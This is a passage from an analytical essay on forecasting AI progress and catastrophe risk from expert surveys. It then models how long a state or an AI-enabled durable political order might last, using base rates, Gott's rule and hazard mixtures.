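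The groups also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the ranges. But opinions on whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely did not follow the same split. Across both groups, ten people thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control very capable AI.

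### The tournament and its scores

The sceptics came from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. It asked superforecasters and domain experts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

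Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines so that the organisers could compare forecasters' short-range skill with their long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that answers are now available for 38 of the 172 questions, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The institute's report on the scores, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. On this evidence, there is no reason to prefer the lower risk estimates just because they came from superforecasters.

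Both groups' forecasts were years too late on at least one prominent AI question. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for gold.

The superforecasters had expected to wait 13 years but waited three. Assuming slow change would lead to this kind of error, so it is some evidence against starting from that assumption when forecasting AI capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Shrinking the sceptics' 427-year wait for displacement in the same proportion would move the date from 2450 to about 2120, but governments hand over power more slowly than software learns mathematics.

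### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. By repeating questions, the institute can see how opinions change, which a single tournament can't show.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey of April and May 2026, which asked when AGI will exist. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050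 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. Their figures therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and don't reach 50% until roughly 2057, though people often quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which is slightly different from what will be true. An earlier question about the panel's future opinions confused readers, and the institute revised its report after they complained.

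Another question, closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, was how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave the top two levels a combined 35% chance, and superforecasters about 32%. Level 8 remained the most popular answer. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level had risen by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

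The panel may still be underestimating how fast capabilities will improve. One question used METR's measure of the longest software task an AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for an eight-hour task was 2030, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

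In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid case, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

Experts in that survey also forecast how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' democracies, currently classes only China and Russia as authoritarian, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, will have become authoritarian.

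That is a pessimistic forecast by historical standards. If the eight countries faced equal and independent risks, it would imply that each had about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian by 2040, or about 0.9% a year. Treisman's Polity model put the yearly risk for a country like the United States at 0.04%, and that was for ceasing to be a democracy, which is a smaller change. The risks probably aren't independent, since the same AI tools would reach every government at about the same time, so some experts may have assumed a lower average risk but expected several countries to become authoritarian together. Those who gave high numbers argued mostly that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Garfinkel's argument about the falling value of labour would add to the risk, probably over a longer period.

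The question covers whether present institutions survive, but only for 14 years. It doesn't ask whether the new authoritarian regimes would last.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AI's benefits in June and July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. That would be a large gain in health, but far short of the end of ageing that *AGI and Lock-in* considers. The median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5%, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%. Most of the panel seems to imagine a richer, healthier version of the present world, even when the institute tells them to assume very capable AI.

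Forecasters expected average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI improves. Many pointed out that it had hardly changed through the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the recent inflation. This is reference-class reasoning in favour of stability, and it depends on AI being the same sort of shock as a recession or a pandemic.

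None of the questions the institute highlighted from these three surveys is about how long a political order will last or whether the world will settle into one. The latest date in those questions is 2100.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Most evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about world events less than two years away. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. The participants in the 2023 collaboration knew this, and one sceptic sided with what he called Tetlock's original view, that long-range forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead beyond the obvious.

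Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would move, up to 25 years ahead. Such changes are rare, so someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. The fair test is whether experts beat a forecast based on the past rate of change. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts did so on some types of question, even at 25 years, although they were much less accurate than on questions of up to two years.

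Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Borders are the closer match for political stability, so expertise may not help to forecast how long a state or a world order will last. The reference class is the obvious starting point for such forecasts, since knowing more about the particular countries gave specialists no advantage on borders.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed older forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with. Hardly anyone had recorded forecasts in a form that would show whether long-range forecasting works, so his review is not evidence that it fails.

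Good short-range forecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence without fooling themselves, and that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which is a reason to take their views more seriously than a stranger's. But this record doesn't show that they have chosen the right reference class for a world with transformative AI, because people who use different classes can make nearly the same predictions for the next few years. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about the risk of extinction, so scoring their short-term forecasts gives little evidence about which group is right about that risk.

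Even waiting until 2100 would do little to settle which group is right. The sceptics put the probability of no catastrophe by then at 99.88%, and the concerned group put it at 80%. If none happens, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should favour the sceptics by only 56% to 44%.

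## How far the estimate moves when the choices change

We can check how much a thousand-year forecast depends on the choices behind it, even though nobody alive today will be able to see whether it was right. To illustrate, we can ask whether a 250-year-old state, about the age of the United States, will last another 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years. The results aren't forecasts for any real country.

The baseline uses the mean lifetime of 298 years that Ciliberti found for past empires, and assumes a constant hazard rate. A forecaster could change any of these choices:

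- The unit, meaning the kind of institution whose lifetimes the forecaster uses. *Contact Inequality*, a paper about alien civilisations, offers another candidate. *Contact Inequality* (2020) gives a mean of 336 years for past human civilisations, while warning that the sample is not representative.
- The curve, meaning how the hazard changes as the state gets older.
- The clock, meaning whether institutions wear out with calendar time or with the amount of social change.
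- The mixture, meaning how much weight the forecaster puts on the possibility that AI makes the state far more durable than any in the past.

| What changes | Another 100 years | Another 1,000 years | Another 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: empires, mean 298 years | 71% | 3.5% | 3 in 10^15 |
| Unit: Arbesman's empires, mean 220 years | 63% | 1.1% | 2 in 10^20 |
| Unit: past civilisations, mean 336 years | 74% | 5.1% | 1 in 10^13 |
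| Unit: public companies, half-life 10 years | 0.1% | 8 in 10^31 | Practically zero |
| Curve: Gott's rule | 71% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Curve: constant but uncertain hazard | 79% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Clock: change ten times faster from now on | 3.5% | 3 in 10^15 | Practically zero |
| Clock: change ten times faster for 20 years only | 39% | 1.9% | 1 in 10^15 |
| Mixture: 10% weight on a mean of a million years | 74% | 13% | 9.9% |

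The choice of unit and clock affects the estimate most over a century, when the curve and the mixture hardly matter. Over 10,000 years, the curve and the mixture matter most. The estimate stays practically zero with another set of empires, but a different curve or a 10% mixture weight multiplies it by trillions.

Small differences in the hazard also matter more over longer time horizons. Daepp and colleagues' two estimates for public companies correspond to yearly hazards of 9.9% when companies still operating are excluded and 5.8% when they are included. Over ten years, the survival rates are 37% and 56%. Over a hundred years, they are 0.005% and 0.3%, a sixtyfold difference.

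### Gott's rule

In 1969, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He describes his reasoning in *A grim reckoning* (1997). He had come at a random moment in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of that life. If so, it would last another third to three times its current age, or from two years and eight months to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

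The same assumption gives a probability for any length of time. Let A be the state's age and T the number of further years. If we are observing it at a random moment, the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The state lasts at least T more years only if that fraction is no more than A/(A + T), so

P(survive T more years) = A / (A + T)

For our state, this is 250/350 over the next century, or 71%. Under the rule, the yearly hazard is 1 divided by the current age, so it starts at 1 in 250, close to the baseline's 1 in 298, and falls to 1 in 1,250 after another thousand years.

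The two curves agree at 100 years only because the state is 250 years old. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old state a 33% chance of lasting another century and a 1,000-year-old state a 91% chance, while a constant hazard gives both 71%.

Gott tested a 95% version of the rule on the plays running in New York and the world leaders in power when he published it in 1993. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that by 2016 all 42 plays that had closed had done so within the predicted range, as had 94% of the 313 leaders. But the range is wide, with predicted remaining life running from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times that age. For our state, the rule would predict between 6 and 9,750 more years.

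The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott misapplies the rule. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves notes that Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. He also offered Gott $1,000 bets, giving him odds of 2 to 1, that each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, would die before reaching twice its current age. Gott said he didn't do bets and argued that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from Caves's full list of 24. All six dogs had died by the time Caves returned to the argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008).

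Caves accepts that the rule works if we don't know the age of the thing we are observing. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't mean that a particular twelve-year-old dog has a 50% chance of reaching 24. Once we know the age, we should start from what we already believed about lifetimes and rule out the ones that are now too short:

P(survive T more years) = S(A + T) / S(A)

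where S(t) is the chance, before we learn the age, that something of this kind lasts at least t years. This matches Gott's rule only if S(t) falls in proportion to 1/t. Caves thinks that assumption is reasonable only for things with no identifiable time scale, and he points out that human institutions usually have one.

Ord explains how the rule can have a good record and still make bad predictions. If we used it to estimate every person's remaining life at every age, half the estimates would be too high and half too low, but most would be wrong by a lot. Not everyone has sided with Caves. Bradley Monton, who wrote *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001) with Sherri Roush, added a note in 2005 saying he now thought Gott was mostly right when there is no other information.

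For a present-day state, records of how long past states lasted are a better guide than Gott's rule, which uses only the state's current age. A new order created by AI has no such record, but Gott's rule is a poor guide when the order has just begun. Gott warns against using the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin and so aren't observing it at a random time. A forecaster at the start of a new order has the same problem. When the order is a year old, the rule gives it about a 1% chance of lasting another century, only because it is new.

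The rule also fits badly when a forecaster assumes that transformative AI is about to arrive, since that would be a special moment for every existing state. Gott answers people who think the present is special by arguing that we are very unlikely to be living in the one century when some discovery secures a vastly longer future for our species. That may be a reason to doubt that AI will secure such a future, but it doesn't help forecast what happens if it does.

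### Why the record cannot settle the curve

Over a thousand years, the record of empires fits a constant hazard better than Gott's rule. Ciliberti's fitted curve implies that about 73 of his 168 empires reached the age of 250. Gott's rule predicts that about 15 of those would last another thousand years, while a constant hazard predicts two or three. Only two did, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty.

Nobody can check a 10,000-year estimate against the record of past states, because the first known state formed only a little over 5,000 years ago. Suppose that 1% of states were so durable that they would practically never end. They would raise the average chance of lasting 10,000 years from 3 in 10^15 to about 1%, but a random sample of 168 states would have an 18% chance of including none of them. Even if the sample included one, it would look like any other state if it was founded recently.

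Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. In the table's "uncertain hazard" row, the state's hazard is constant but unknown, with every value from zero to twice the baseline equally likely. The longer the state survives, the more likely it is that its hazard was low all along. Ord uses this kind of model to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to keep lasting.

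Nearly all of the chance of long-range survival in this model comes from the possibility that the hazard is close to zero. If the forecaster were certain that the hazard was at least 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting another 10,000 years would fall from 3% to about 1 in 700,000. The forecaster can't use past states to rule out a lower hazard or to show that one near zero is possible.

Gott's rule can also come from an uncertain hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who showed that averaging over certain spreads of constant hazards gives a survival probability of

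1 / (1 + kT)

This happens when the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Setting k to 1/250 gives Gott's rule for our state. That distribution includes a 2.5% chance that the yearly hazard is below 1 in 10,000, which accounts for most of the 2.4% in the table. Anyone who uses Gott's rule is therefore implicitly making an assumption about very low hazards.

Evidence that states become more likely to end as they get older wouldn't by itself rule out a long tail. Ord shows that the tail survives even if each state's hazard rises as a power of its age, such as its square, as long as we are uncertain enough about how large the hazard is. The tail disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old people. Scheffer and colleagues found a much slower rise, with the hazard increasing for two centuries and then leveling off.

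A curve can also fit the data well and still be wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the performance of AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this chance probably falls as a task continues, so agents do better on very long tasks than his first curve suggested. Researchers can test the two curves by giving agents more long tasks, but a similar test for states would take thousands of years.

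### Which clock to use

If institutions wear out with social change, and AI made that change ten times faster, the baseline mean of 298 years would fall to about 30 calendar years. The state's chance of surviving the next century would then be 3.5%, the same as its chance of surviving a thousand years at the old pace.

When the hazard is constant, multiplying it by c raises the survival probability to the power c. If a hundred years of faster change count as a thousand ordinary ones, the hazard is ten times higher, and the state's chance of surviving falls from 71.5% to about 3.5% (0.715 to the tenth power). Gott's rule is much less sensitive to this change and gives the state a 20% chance.

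A uniform speed-up is an extreme assumption, since faster change wouldn't make rulers die sooner. If half of the baseline hazard became ten times larger and the rest stayed the same, the chance of surviving the century would be 16%. The speed-up might also be temporary. The table's 20-year burst adds 180 years' worth of ordinary risk, which cuts the chance of surviving any period longer than the burst by about 45%. The chance of surviving a century falls from 71% to 39%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years falls from 3.5% to 1.9%.

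Economic growth could serve as a rough guide to how quickly institutional risk builds up. Advanced economies now grow by around 2% a year, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected 5% in 2050. If institutional risk rose in the same proportion and stayed there, the century figure would be 43%. This assumes that growth itself weakens institutions, even though Treisman found that faster growth was associated with fewer democratic breakdowns.

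The case for assuming much faster change usually starts with AI speeding up its own development. The 2026 evidence described earlier shows very fast progress in AI, but not how much of it AI caused. For example, METR's task-length record could have doubled in the spring because AI did much of the research, or because people used more computing power and better methods.

Even with clear proof that AI was speeding up AI research, a forecaster wouldn't know how fast to run the clock for governments. In 2026, surveys still gave conflicting results on whether use of generative AI at work was rising. Laboratories can adopt a new tool in days, while elections happen every few years and judges often serve for decades. A forecaster who uses the tenfold clock should therefore say which causes of political failure would speed up tenfold, and for how long.

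### A small chance of a very durable order

*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to think that AI could lower an institution's hazard enormously. A forecaster who finds them only partly convincing might put 90% weight on the historical hazard and 10% on the state becoming an order with a mean lifetime of a million years. The chance of survival is then

P(survive T years) = 0.9 × exp(−T/298) + 0.1 × exp(−T/1,000,000)

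Over 10,000 years, the first term is about 2 in 10^15 and the second is 9.9%, so the answer comes almost entirely from the forecaster's 10%, which isn't derived from any base rate. If the forecaster chose 1% instead, the answer would be about 1%, and with 50% it would be about 50%. Over the next century, raising the forecaster's number from 1% to 50% would only raise the answer from 72% to 86%.

The durable order's mean lifetime of a million years affects the estimate much less than the weight does. If the mean were 100,000 years, the 10,000-year figure would still be 9.0%. If it were ten million years, the figure would be just under 10%.

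Averaging the hazards before calculating the chance of survival would be a serious mistake. The weighted average hazard is about 1 in 331 a year, which gives a chance of about 8 in 10^14 of lasting 10,000 years. That is too low by a factor of a trillion, because the state never faces the average hazard. It faces either the ordinary hazard, in which case it almost certainly ends within 10,000 years, or the tiny one, in which case it almost certainly lasts that long.

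The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discounting, the practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits the further in the future they are. He was concerned with projects whose effects last for centuries, such as limiting climate change or storing radioactive waste. Economists usually discount at a constant rate, which makes even a disaster seem trivial if it is far enough away. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), Weitzman asked what happens if we don't know the right rate.

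Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and we want to know what $1 million paid in 400 years is worth today. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives 11 cents. But the money is worth about $18,300 today at 1% and far less than a cent at 7%, so the average value is about $9,160. Discounting at a single rate of about 1.2% would give the same result. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate approaches 1%.

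Weitzman's point is that we should average the discount factors, meaning today's value of a future dollar, instead of the rates. Ord notes that the mathematics is identical for uncertain hazards. If a forecaster gives probability p to each possible hazard h, the overall hazard after T years is an average of the possible hazards, with each one weighted in proportion to

p × exp(−hT)

The longer the state survives, the less weight each hazard keeps, and higher hazards lose weight faster. The lowest hazard therefore eventually outweighs all the others combined, however small its starting weight. In our mixture, the durable and less durable kinds of state become equally likely if the state survives another 655 years. If it survives 1,000 years, the chance that it is the durable kind is 76%, rising to about 99% after 2,000.

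The idea has affected public policy. Freeman, Groom and Pizer describe how Britain and France adopted discount rates that decline over time, and ask whether the United States should do the same. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much the uncertainty matters. According to the paper, past data can't distinguish a model in which rates tend to return to an average from one in which they wander freely. A forecaster of permanent political orders has less evidence than these economists, with no past cases from which to estimate the 10%.

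Weitzman's result also depends on the low rate lasting. He notes that if low rates persist for a very long time but not forever, his conclusion holds for distant centuries but can fail for more distant millennia. The same is true of hazards. Suppose the durable order has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing whatever protects it and returning to the ordinary hazard. The mixture's 10,000-year figure then falls from 9.9% to about 6 in a million. A forecaster therefore has to argue both that the protection would work at first and that it would last.

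The mixture also makes the mean lifetime misleading. The state's mean remaining lifetime is about 100,000 years, but its median is about 240. Even a 0.1% weight on the million-year order would raise the mean from 298 years to about 1,300. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, similarly finds that the expected value of trying to improve the far future may come largely from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Anyone who makes decisions by expected lifetime has the same difficulty, since their choice could depend mostly on whether they gave the million-year order a weight of 0.1% or 0.01%.

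### How to report such a forecast

A bare statement that our state has a 71% chance of surviving the century leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A fuller report could fit in a few lines:

- Class: past empires, leaving out companies and written constitutions.
- Unit: an empire as Ciliberti defines and dates it.
- Curve: a constant hazard with a mean lifetime of 298 years.
- Clock: calendar years, with no speed-up from AI.
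- Weights: 100% on the historical hazard.
- Result: 71% over the next century, with a range of 3.5% to 79% under the other curves, clocks and weights in the table.

The low end of the range comes from assuming that AI permanently speeds up every cause of collapse tenfold. If a reader finds that far-fetched and drops it, the lowest figure becomes 39%, from the 20-year burst. The range also leaves out the company figures, which could be put back in by a reader who thinks that AI companies might take over the work of governments.

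Averaging the rows makes sense only if the forecaster has given each row a weight and can defend it, and the report should then include those weights. The nine figures for 10,000 years have an unweighted average of 1.7%, but that number depends on how many variations the forecaster included. Adding two more estimates based on companies would lower it to 1.4% without adding any evidence about states.

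For very long horizons, it is most useful to report the probability of a near-permanent order and the reasons for it, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own number. If they think there is a 2% chance that AI will make the state last about a million years, they should put its chance of surviving the next 10,000 years at about 2%, whichever set of empires they started from.
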